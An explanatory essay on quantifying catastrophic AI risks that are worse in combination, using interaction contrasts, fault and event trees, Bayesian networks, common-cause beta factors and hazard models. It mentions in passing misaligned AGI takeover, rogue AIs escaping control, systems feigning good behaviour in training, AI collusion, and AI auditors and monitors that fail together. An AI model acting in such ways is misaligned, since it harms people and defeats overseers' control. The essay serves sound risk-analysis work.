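# Modelling AI risks that are worse in combination than separately

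## What it means for combined AI risks to exceed the sum of separate ones

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes, or helps to cause, harm on the scale of a global disaster. Authors set different thresholds for such harm. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for an event, or set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Most authors then break the risk down by cause, and an analyst can estimate the risk from each cause and add up the results to get a single number. If two failures are more dangerous together than at different times, that sum leaves out the extra risk. Modelling combined risk means estimating how large that extra risk is.

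### Routes and contributing failures

A route is one causal path by which AI could lead to catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists four sources of risk: malicious use; an AI race, in which companies or states sacrifice safety for speed; organisational failures that cause accidents; and rogue AIs, which are systems that escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks, which result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy.

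Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes, most of which involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human values, might take over. People might misuse an aligned AGI. A state might start a war to stop a rival from building AGI. Successive smaller disruptions might weaken societies until they collapse. Competitive pressure might also lead humans to gradually hand power to AI systems until humans can no longer take it back.

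These lists cover much the same risks but divide them differently, which affects the arithmetic. Going from four routes to five raises the number of pairs from six to ten. If an analyst merges two routes into one, any risk from their combination becomes part of the single estimate and no longer counts as excess. Any excess over the sum therefore depends on the list of routes used.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and predicts that most real-world AI risks will involve combinations of them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an illustrative example, which it does not quantify: an AI race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it.

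Nothing in that chain is yet a catastrophe. The leak is a contributing failure, meaning a serious failure on one route that may or may not lead to catastrophe. The leaked system may sit unused. Similarly, operators may notice that a system is misaligned in time to shut it down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates four steps: the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of the barriers against it, and the loss of realistic recovery options. It separates them because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. A joint state is a period in which contributing failures are present on two or more routes at once, such as a month in which a misaligned system is running inside a company's network while a hostile group is using a stolen copy of a different system.

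### Why the sum is a ceiling for complete catastrophes

Taken literally, the idea that combined risks can exceed the sum of separate ones looks like a mistake in elementary probability. For any two catastrophes,

P(at least one) = P(first) + P(second) − P(both).

The last term is never negative, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. The same limit holds for any number of catastrophes. If five independent routes each have a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, the sum is 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum correctly argue that several independent catastrophic risks raise the probability of a catastrophe, but that probability is still below the sum.

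The paradox disappears when the risks being added are contributing failures rather than complete catastrophes. Two failures that a society would survive singly may be fatal together, and a list of separate routes to catastrophe omits their combination. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the logical structure, in which a disaster may occur if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 holds alone. An analyst who considers each condition by itself will count C3, assign zero risk to C1 and C2, and miss the risk that C1 and C2 pose together.

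Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same possibility in causal terms. Disturbances that would be manageable separately may do more damage when they coincide, reinforce one another and weaken the capacity to respond. They do not argue that this is more likely than direct, widespread disruption or a single consequential act, and the logic does not show whether it is. It shows only that an excess is possible, and the size of that excess depends on two quantities that someone has to estimate.

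### The interaction contrast and the excess-risk identity

Epidemiologists, who study how causes of disease combine, already have a measure for how much worse two things are together. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, compare the effect of two exposures together with the effects of each considered separately. Carried over to AI, the exposures are two contributing failures, A and B, and the outcome is catastrophe. Write p₀₀ for the probability of catastrophe when neither failure is present, p₁₀ when only A is, p₀₁ when only B is, and p₁₁ when both are. The interaction contrast is

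p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

The contrast adds back the background risk p₀₀ because subtracting p₁₀ and p₀₁ removes it twice. If the contrast is positive, the failures are superadditive, meaning their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

To get from the contrast to total risk, suppose first that there is no background risk, so that p₀₀ is zero. Let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities of the two failures over some period, and P(AB) the probability of the joint state. Failure A then occurs without B with probability P(A) − P(AB), and B occurs without A with probability P(B) − P(AB). Weighting each situation by its danger gives

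total risk = p₁₀ × [P(A) − P(AB)] + p₀₁ × [P(B) − P(AB)] + p₁₁ × P(AB).

Collecting the terms that contain P(AB) turns this into

total risk = p₁₀ × P(A) + p₀₁ × P(B) + (p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁) × P(AB).

The first two terms are the separate routes, each the probability of a failure times the danger of that failure alone. The third term is the excess risk, which is the interaction contrast times the probability of the joint state. If there is a background risk, the total starts from p₀₀, each route includes only what its failure adds to p₀₀, and the last term uses the full contrast. The derivation does not assume that the failures are independent.

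Suppose, for illustration, that two failures each have a probability of 0.10, and that catastrophe follows with probability 0.05 after either failure alone and 0.40 after both. Counted separately, each failure contributes 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the risk, for a sum of 0.010. The interaction contrast is 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.30. If the failures are independent, both occur with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the excess is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 and the total risk is 0.013. Now suppose that one failure raises the probability of the other to 0.5, while each keeps its overall probability of 0.10. Both then occur with probability 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the excess rises to 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 and the total to 0.025, two and a half times the separate sum. The probability of both failures can't exceed that of the rarer one, so the excess in this example can be at most 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030.

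The figure of 0.40 is a strong assumption. If the two failures were independent chances of catastrophe, the danger in the joint state would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.0975, and the contrast would be very slightly negative. Using 0.40 assumes that each failure makes the other worse, for example by disabling something that would have contained it.

The contrast is also limited because p₁₁ cannot exceed one. Two failures that each lead to catastrophe with probability 0.6 have a contrast of at most −0.2, so superadditive risk is mainly a concern for failures that people expect to survive when each occurs on its own.

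"The danger of failure A" can mean the danger of A alone, as it does in the identity, or the average danger of A when B sometimes happens too. In the independent version of the example, that average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085. An analyst who multiplies it by each failure's probability of 0.10 and adds the two products gets 0.017, which is more than the true total of 0.013 because it counts catastrophes in the joint state twice. Estimates of this sort already include the interaction, so adding an excess term would make the error worse.

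The identity also has a causal interpretation only if the probabilities in it do. VanderWeele and Knol point out that comparisons of observed risks may not reflect the effects of the exposures themselves. If two AI failures tend to coincide during wars, and wars are dangerous anyway, p₁₁ will be high largely because of the wars. The identity would still hold, but preventing one of the failures would not remove the excess.

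### Why "no interaction" depends on the scale

The contrast measures departures from addition, but analysts could instead choose a multiplicative scale, which can give the opposite result. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 with neither failure, 0.05 with either one alone and 0.15 with both. Each failure alone adds 0.04 to the background risk, so if the effects were additive, the probability with both would be 0.09. The actual probability is higher, giving a contrast of 0.06, so the combined effect is more than additive. Each failure alone also makes catastrophe five times as likely, so if the effects were multiplicative, both together would make it 25 times as likely, a probability of 0.25. They actually make it 15 times as likely, so the combined effect is less than multiplicative. Two analysts with identical data could therefore correctly report that the failures amplify each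 other or that they dampen each other, depending on the scale each used.

In real data, a combined risk can be higher than adding the separate effects would predict but lower than multiplying them would. VanderWeele and Knol use a study of lung cancer in which the risk was 0.0011 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.0067 for non-smokers with it, 0.0095 for smokers without it and 0.0450 for smokers with it. The interaction contrast is 0.0299, meaning that the combined risk exceeds the additive prediction by that amount. Yet the combined risk is only 0.78 times what multiplying the separate risk ratios would predict. They add that if both exposures have any effect, there must be interaction on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two AI risks interact is therefore almost uninformative unless the scale is named.

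The additive scale is the relevant one for total risk. In the asbestos example, removing asbestos lowers a smoker's risk by 0.0355 and a non-smoker's by 0.0056, so clearing it from smokers' homes first prevents more cancers. Ranking by risk ratio would put non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplies their risk by about 6.1 and smokers' risk by about 4.7. The ratio is larger among non-smokers only because they start from a much lower risk.

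The AI example has the same structure. Preventing failure B when A is already present cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.10, from 0.15 to 0.05. Preventing it when A is absent cuts the probability by only 0.04, from 0.05 to 0.01, although the proportional reduction is greater. A regulator that can guard against B only some of the time should therefore do so when A has already happened. The identity also supports using the additive scale, because total probability is a weighted sum and the additive contrast is exactly what the joint state contributes beyond the separate routes. With no background risk, the risk ratios are undefined because they would require division by zero.

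Epidemiologists have long argued about whether to measure interaction on the additive or the multiplicative scale. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favours the additive scale, partly because it matters for public health whatever the underlying biology. VanderWeele and Knol advise assessing both. But *A Tutorial on Interaction* cites a review in which only one of 75 studies from leading epidemiological journals reported a measure of additive interaction. It attributes this largely to convenience, since standard software prints the multiplicative measure automatically. Anyone who borrows an interaction estimate from another field needs to check which scale it is on before putting it into the identity.

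### Dependence and interaction

Dependence means that one failure changes the probability of another. It affects how often failures coincide, while the interaction contrast measures how dangerous they are when they do. The everyday term "compound" covers both. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two sources of dependence. One failure may cause another, as when damaged infrastructure impairs communication, or a common cause, such as reliance on the same AI model, may produce several failures without any of them causing the others.

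In the table, each failure has an overall probability of 0.10 and a danger of 0.05 when it occurs alone, and there is no background risk. Only the probability and danger of the joint state vary.

| Probability of catastrophe after both failures | Interaction contrast | Total risk if the failures are independent (joint state 0.01) | Total risk if one raises the other to 0.5 (joint state 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
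| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0130 | 0.0250 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.0092 | 0.0060 |

Dependence makes failures coincide more often, but this doesn't change the total when the contrast is zero, because coinciding adds no extra harm. When the contrast is positive, dependence turns a small excess into a large one. Evidence that AI failures tend to occur together is therefore of little use for estimating total risk without evidence of how much worse they are together, and vice versa.

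These figures assume that dependence leaves the overall frequency of each failure unchanged, but it may not. If B has a probability of 0.10 without A and 0.5 with it, B's overall probability rises to 0.14. The separate routes now sum to 0.012, and the total is 0.027. Part of the harm A does in this version comes from causing more of B rather than from interaction.

Correlation between contributing failures can raise the total risk, through the contrast, but if the probability of each complete catastrophe is fixed, positive correlation between the catastrophes lowers the chance that at least one occurs. Take two catastrophes with a probability of 0.10 each. The chance of at least one is 0.20 if they are mutually exclusive, 0.19 if they are independent, 0.15 if either raises the probability of the other to 0.5, and 0.10 if they always occur together. Positive correlation puts more of the bad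 outcomes into the same possible futures and leaves more futures with none. Correlation between AI catastrophes is therefore not a reason to expect a total above the simple sum. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the catastrophic risks may even be anti-correlated, because learning that takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic might make catastrophic misuse more probable.

The contrast can also be negative, as in the bottom row of the table. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, suggest such a trade-off, in which people who try to misuse an AGI that does not reliably pursue their goals may be unable to carry out plans that would cause a catastrophe.

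### Adding severity instead of probability

Some claims about combined AI risks concern the amount of harm. For instance, *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares the harm from interacting factors with the sum of the harms each would cause in isolation. Amounts of harm, unlike probabilities, can exceed one, so such a claim can be true without the adjustments that probabilities require.

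The identity also holds when expected loss replaces the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that either of two failures alone would kill one million people, that both together would kill 50 million, and that each has an independent probability of 0.10. Counted separately, the failures give an expected loss of 200,000 deaths. If both occur, which has a probability of 0.01, they kill 48 million more people than the sum of their separate tolls. This adds 480,000 expected deaths, for a total of 680,000. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that expected losses across different domains always add up, whether or not the domains are independent. This is consistent with the example because their rule applies to losses as they occur within the interacting system, and they warn against taking those losses unchanged from scenarios that treat each domain in isolation.

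They also warn that expected loss and the probability of a catastrophe are not interchangeable. In the example just given, the harm is heavily superadditive, but no outcome reaches 100 million deaths, so the probability of catastrophe is zero throughout by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition. If instead each failure alone would kill 60 million people and both together 120 million, the deaths are exactly additive. But neither failure alone is a catastrophe and the two together certainly are, so the interaction contrast in probability is one, its largest possible value.

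## Theory: interaction terms, fault trees and event trees

The excess-risk identity requires a probability of catastrophe for each combination of two failures, and the probability that both failures occur. Few analysts fill in these numbers one by one when there are many failures. Statisticians and engineers have formulas and diagrams that generate the numbers, each with built-in assumptions about how failures combine. The common methods are static, meaning they describe which failures occur over a period but not when.

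### Product terms inside an S-shaped curve

Statisticians usually represent an interaction by multiplying two variables together and giving the product its own coefficient. Sienicki and Sienicki do this in an illustrative score for a single route to catastrophe:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Each z is a risk factor, such as an AI system's autonomy, its access to the outside world or the weakness of its safeguards. The intercept b₀ sets the starting level, bᵢ is the weight of one factor, and bᵢⱼ is the extra weight of a pair. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any total into a score between zero and one. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at a total of zero, where the score is one-half.

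The products in this formula pair up factors within one route. A second function, which Sienicki and Sienicki leave unspecified, combines the routes. To represent a joint state, an analyst would have to apply the formula to contributing failures from different routes, setting each z to 1 if the failure is present and 0 if it is absent. If the score is then read as a probability of catastrophe, the interaction contrast is

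σ(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₁₂) − σ(b₀ + b₁) − σ(b₀ + b₂) + σ(b₀).

Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, derive this expression for the logit model, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes that uses the same curve. The result depends on all four coefficients, so b₁₂ alone does not determine even the sign of the result. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that a positive coefficient in their own score does not guarantee a positive interaction in the output.

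Three made-up cases show how far the coefficient and the contrast can diverge.

| Probability with neither failure | With either one alone | Product coefficient b₁₂ | Probability with both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.215 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.44 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.12 |

The first row has no product term, yet its failures are strongly superadditive. The lower part of the curve bends upwards, so equal steps in the total produce larger and larger steps in probability. The second row has the same probabilities as the earlier example of failures that were more than additive but less than multiplicative, with a positive contrast and a negative coefficient. In the third row, either failure alone brings the probability past the middle of the curve, so the other can add little.

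The coefficient b₁₂ shows whether one failure multiplies the odds of catastrophe by more when the other failure is present, where the odds are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability that it does not happen. For small probabilities, this is close to interaction on the multiplicative scale. It is easy to confuse b₁₂ with the interaction in probability. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles with interaction terms in such models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly.

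Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for the coefficients and state that neither the coefficients nor the form of the equation is calibrated. This matters because the curve can produce an excess by itself. In the first row of the table, it created a contrast of 0.125 from two failures that each add only 0.04. An analyst who chose the curve for convenience would have assumed a large interaction without evidence.

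The curve also never reaches zero, so if a failure cannot cause a catastrophe alone, the analyst has to impose that separately. Multiplying all the factors together would allow zeros, but it would also make every factor necessary, since the whole score is zero if any factor is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this too strong as a general rule. For example, a single action can have lasting effects even if the system that took it stops running.

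### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers more often start from a diagram of what has to go wrong. A fault tree begins with an undesired outcome and works back to its causes through logic gates. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate passes one if any of them does. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such trees help analysts find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome. A cut set that contains failures from two routes is a joint failure.

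A fault tree can show how a misalignment failure, in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control, and an international crisis could lead to catastrophe, separately or together. Catastrophe is at the top of the tree, above an OR gate fed by three AND gates. The first AND gate combines the misalignment failure with a failure of containment. The second combines the crisis with uncontrolled escalation. The third combines the misalignment failure and the crisis with a breakdown that neither would cause alone. For example, governments that blame each other for the system's actions might refuse to share the information needed to stop it. If the analyst leaves out the third gate, the tree omits the joint route to catastrophe, even if its other probabilities are accurate.

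An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, branching wherever a later step could go either way. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company releasing, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Each branch probability is conditional on the branches before it, so the probability of detection is the probability given that attackers have already adapted the model. Multiplying the probabilities along a path therefore doesn't require the steps to be independent.

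Suppose the misalignment failure has a probability of 0.05 over some period, and the probability of a crisis is 0.30 if the failure happens and 0.10 if it does not. The tree has four paths.

| Misalignment failure | International crisis | Probability of this path | Probability of catastrophe on this path | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.05) | Yes (0.30) | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.00300 |
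| Yes (0.05) | No (0.70) | 0.035 | 0.02 | 0.00070 |
| No (0.95) | Yes (0.10) | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.00095 |
| No (0.95) | No (0.90) | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.00465. The top row is the joint branch, and its outcome probability of 0.20 is a separate judgement that doesn't follow from the 0.02 and 0.01 below it. Counted separately, the misalignment failure contributes 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0010, and the crisis contributes its overall probability times its outcome probability, 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.0011. The remaining 0.00255 is the excess risk, which equals the contrast of 0.17 times the joint state's probability of 0.015.

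An error in either of two columns can reduce or remove that excess without making the tree look less complete. If the analyst uses 0.10 as the probability of the crisis on both branches, the probability of the joint state falls to 0.005 and the excess to 0.00085. If the analyst treats the two failures as independent causes of catastrophe, the outcome probability on the joint branch is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.03, and the excess disappears.

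An event tree also fixes the order of events. If a crisis came first and pushed a government into deploying an untested system, a tree that starts from the misalignment failure would put the steps in the wrong order. The analyst could draw a second tree that starts from the crisis, but would then have to avoid counting the path with both failures twice.

Touzet and colleagues recommend both fault trees and event trees for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists, as one benefit of structured risk models, that they can capture interactions between AI capabilities.

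Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues are more doubtful about fault trees in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network does not divide up this way, and an AI system may find routes to failure that nobody included in the tree. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. The problem is especially serious for joint failures, because there are many more possible combinations than single failures, and a tree assigns zero probability to any combination it omits.

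Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for coarse probability bands, for example one order of magnitude wide, rather than precise probabilities. This is reasonable given how little data exists, but bands that wide can hide an interaction. In the example, the separate routes sum to 0.0021 and the true total is 0.00465. Both fall between 0.001 and 0.01, so an assessor who ignored the joint branch would choose the same band as one who included it.

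### Bayesian networks and the noisy-OR

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an event or condition and each arrow shows a direct influence on another node's probability. Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probability for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. If the misalignment failure and the crisis both point to catastrophe, the catastrophe node's table has four rows, with the values 0.20, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 from the event tree. A full table can represent any contrast, positive or negative.

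Networks handle common causes more naturally than trees do. Suppose that an AI race has a probability of 0.2, and that the two failures each have a probability of 0.30 during a race and 0.05 otherwise. Each failure then has an overall probability of 0.10. The failures are independent of each other both when there is a race and when there isn't. But the probability that both happen is 0.2 × 0.30² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.02, twice what it would be if they were independent overall. In the network, an arrow leads from the race to each failure, and no arrow connects the failures. If this network is right, preventing the misalignment failure would not make a crisis less likely, but preventing the race would make both less likely.

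Touzet and colleagues value these networks because they let analysts audit a model's assumptions and update its probabilities as evidence arrives. They add that the arrangement of arrows is itself a strong assumption that is hard to validate.

Full tables become long when many arrows lead to one node, and modellers often replace them with a shortcut, the noisy-OR. It gives each cause that is present its own independent chance of producing the effect. The effect fails to occur only if every one of those causes fails to produce it. With no background risk, two causes together give

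p₁₁ = 1 − (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁) = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₁₀p₀₁.

The interaction contrast is therefore −p₁₀p₀₁, which is never positive, so the noisy-OR shortcut rules out synergy by construction. In the running example, it would put the danger of the joint state at about 0.03 instead of 0.20, and changing the single-cause probabilities to correct this would distort the single-cause cases. A noisy-OR network can still contain dependence through a common cause such as the race, but finding no superadditive risk in its output is not evidence that there is none.

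A modeller can correct the formula by adding the joint state as a third cause with its own chance of producing catastrophe, which in the example would have to be about 0.175. This third cause plays the same role as the third AND gate in the fault tree, and the modeller still has to estimate its chance of producing catastrophe.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers have long quantified failures that coincide, mainly because their plants rely on redundant equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's founding guide, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), defines common-cause failures as the dependent failures whose causes the model does not explicitly include. Analysts first build the logic model, then identify groups of components that might fail together, add common-cause events estimated from historical data,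 and calculate the result. The common-cause term is therefore a residual, and it should shrink if an analyst later gives one of the shared causes its own node in the model. Otherwise, the model will count that cause twice.

The simplest version is the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner, and the remaining failures happen independently. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p,

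P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01 would both fail with probability 0.0001 if they were independent. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times as high. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of that probability. Adding a third safeguard that the same cause also disables would lower the probability only to about 0.0010, compared with 0.000001 for three independent safeguards.

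This calculation is a special case of the excess-risk identity. If catastrophe follows exactly when both safeguards fail, neither failure is dangerous alone and the contrast is one. All of the risk is then excess risk, equal to the probability that both safeguards fail. With redundant safeguards, evidence that their failures are dependent is therefore enough by itself to revise the estimate of total risk, which is not true of contributing failures in general.

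The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in a group. The alpha-factor model instead estimates how often a failure event involves exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. A literature review co-written by Punnekkat, of Mälardalen University, attributes the beta-factor model's wide use to its inclusion in IEC 61508, a safety standard for all industries. US nuclear assessments mostly use more detailed related models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

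Ma and colleagues report that when motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1% of failure events involve two pumps. Each such event contains two pump failures, so beta for a pair of pumps is roughly 2%. With that value, the two safeguards above would both fail with probability 0.0003, which is three times the independent figure rather than eleven times. The share also depends on the cause, and is about 3.5% among pump failures with environmental causes, such as extreme temperatures or debris.

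The NRC's database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the shortage of data to make these estimates increasingly difficult to update. The nuclear industry has this problem despite decades of records on near-identical pumps, so an AI developer with a handful of newly designed safeguards can't expect to estimate its own beta from failure records.

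The developer can at least list what the safeguards share. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to an AI system that audits another AI system. The shared components they list include the underlying model, the alignment training data, the tools, the guardrails and the hosting environment. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns groups of language models that check the same material, adds prompt templates and the document collections the models consult. Models from different families may also share sources of training data.

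Some common causes of failure are conditions rather than components. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques, or methods of making AI systems behave as intended, against seven conditions in which they might fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, systems that learn early in training to feign good behaviour, and collusion between systems. They find that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one are relatively easy to implement but share almost all their weaknesses. Direct intervention on a model's internal representations and debate between AI systems have mostly different weaknesses, which makes them a more promising pair. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and a cross in their table means only that a condition might defeat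 a technique. The analysis identifies possible common causes but doesn't estimate beta.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when an auditor comes from the same model family as the system it audits, the system also misses 90% of the faults the auditor misses. They state this figure as an input rather than measuring it, though experiments on shared errors among AI models offer some evidence on the question. If the same figure held for the two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01, they would fail together with probability 0.009, and the second would stop only a tenth of what got past the first.

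Safeguards may not be independent even when they share no parts. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. A developer who buys two monitors from unrelated companies should still expect some attacks to be hard for both to detect.

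### How many numbers a model needs

With k yes-or-no factors, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs and 2ᵏ combinations. The table shows how many values an analyst has to supply to specify the probability of catastrophe under each approach. The count for the noisy-OR includes a value for background risk.

| Factors | Pairs | Noisy-OR | S-shaped score with all pairs | Full probability table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
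| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 21 | 8 | 29 | 128 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

Sienicki and Sienicki list seven factors for autonomous misalignment alone, so modelling that route would need 29 coefficients or 128 probabilities even if every factor were yes-or-no. These counts leave out how likely each combination of factors is to occur, which takes up to 2ᵏ − 1 further numbers for k factors. A Bayesian network needs fewer of these further numbers when the analyst can justify leaving out arrows between factors.

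The practical compromise is to keep the pairwise interaction terms and drop the higher-order ones. Whether this is safe depends on the dropped terms. For three failures, the total risk is the sum of the three separate routes, the three pairwise excesses, and the dropped term, which is a three-way contrast multiplied by the probability that all three failures occur. The epidemiological paper *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* similarly extends measures of additive interaction to any number of factors, provided none is protective.

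Suppose that three failures each have a probability of 0.10, and that the probability of harm is 0.05 after any one alone and 0.40 after any two. If the failures are independent, the single-failure and pairwise terms add up to 0.024, and all three failures occur together with probability 0.001. If a third failure never reduces the probability of harm, that probability is between 0.40 and 1 after all three. An analyst could then defend dropping the three-way term, because doing so changes the total by less than 3%.

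Now suppose that a common cause produces all three failures at once with probability 0.05, and that they never coincide otherwise. The pairwise model gives a total risk of 0.060, because it counts the same joint state once for each of the three pairs. The true total is between 0.028 and 0.058. Dropping the three-way term therefore overstates the risk even if all three failures together make catastrophe certain, and the estimate may be more than twice the true value.

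Dropping higher-order terms is therefore defensible when three or more failures coincide much less often than two, and when the serious harm does not depend on three or more happening together. Redundant safeguards violate the second condition. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing, where disaster occurs only if all ten fail. The risk of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. A pairwise model would put the risk at zero in both cases, because two failures do no harm while the other eight safeguards hold.

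## Theory: failures that raise each other's likelihood over time

Suppose two independent contributing failures each have a 10% chance of happening during a decade. A static fault tree gives a 1% probability that both happen. But they form a joint state only if they overlap, which depends on how long they last. If both happen at random times in the decade, they overlap in fewer than 2% of cases when each lasts a month, and in 36% when each lasts two years. The longer failures make the joint state about twenty times as likely, but the tree gives 1% in both cases.

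Order can also matter. Governments may cooperate to find a stolen AI model if the theft comes before an international crisis, but not if it comes during one. An AND gate gives the same result for both sequences. Also, an early failure may raise the chance of a later one only until someone repairs the damage. Analysts represent these effects by replacing probabilities over a fixed period with rates.

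### Hazard rates and recovery

A hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that the event has not yet happened. A constant hazard of 0.02 a year gives the event a probability of 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10), or about 18%, over ten years. A conditional hazard also depends on what else has happened. For example, the hazard of catastrophe might be higher after a cyberattack disables the monitoring of AI systems.

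A multi-state model lists the states the world could be in and gives a rate for each move between them. Some moves are failures and others are recoveries. Catastrophe is an absorbing state, one that the process can enter but never leave. In the standard version, a Markov model, the rates depend only on the current state, not on how or when the process entered it.

The smallest useful example has two states besides catastrophe. The hazard of catastrophe is 0.001 a year in normal conditions and 0.02 a year in a weakened state. Society enters the weakened state at a rate of 0.05 a year and stays there for two years on average, so it recovers at a rate of 0.5 a year. In the long run, the share of time that it spends weakened is

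0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%,

and the average hazard is

0.91 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0027 a year.

Two-thirds of the risk comes from the 9% of the time when society is weakened. If recovery takes one year instead of two, the weakened share falls to about 5% and the average hazard to about 0.0019. Halving the rate at which society enters the weakened state would have the same effect, because the share depends only on the entry rate multiplied by the average stay. Faster recovery can therefore reduce risk as much as prevention does, but a tree that records only whether a failure happened cannot show this.

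This calculation does not account for catastrophe ending the process, which cuts some weakened periods short. Including this effect lowers the long-run hazard from 0.00273 to 0.00267. The average can also mislead about present risk, because a society that is already weakened faces a current hazard of 0.02, about seven times the average.

### A model with four states

A model with two contributing failures, A and B, has four states besides catastrophe. Each state has its own hazard of catastrophe, and the rate at which one failure begins can depend on whether the other is present.

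| Current state | Rate at which A begins | Rate at which B begins | Hazard of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | a₀ | b₀ | h₀₀ |
| A only | – | b₁ | h₁₀ |
| B only | a₁ | – | h₀₁ |
| Both | – | – | h₁₁ |

Each failure also has a recovery rate, which may be lower when both are present. The failures' dependence comes from the rates at which they begin and end. If a₁ is greater than a₀, B makes A more likely, and if repairs slow down in the joint state, that state lasts longer. The interaction comes from the hazards in the last column and is measured by the contrast h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀. The hazards of independent causes add exactly, so a contrast of zero means that the failures do not make each other more dangerous. The excess-risk identity still holds, so the excess in the average hazard equals this contrast times the share of time spent in the joint state.

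For illustration, suppose each failure begins at a rate of 0.05 a year when the other is absent and takes a year to repair when it occurs alone. The hazard of catastrophe is zero when neither failure is present and 0.001 a year when only one is. The table compares different assumptions about what happens when both are present.

| Onset and repair | Share of time with both failures | Average hazard if the joint hazard is 0.002 (no interaction) | Average hazard if the joint hazard is 0.02 |
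|---|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 0.2% | 0.00010 | 0.00014 |
| Each failure begins ten times as fast while the other is present | 2.2% | 0.00013 | 0.00053 |
| As above, and each repair takes two years while both are present | 4.3% | 0.00017 | 0.00096 |

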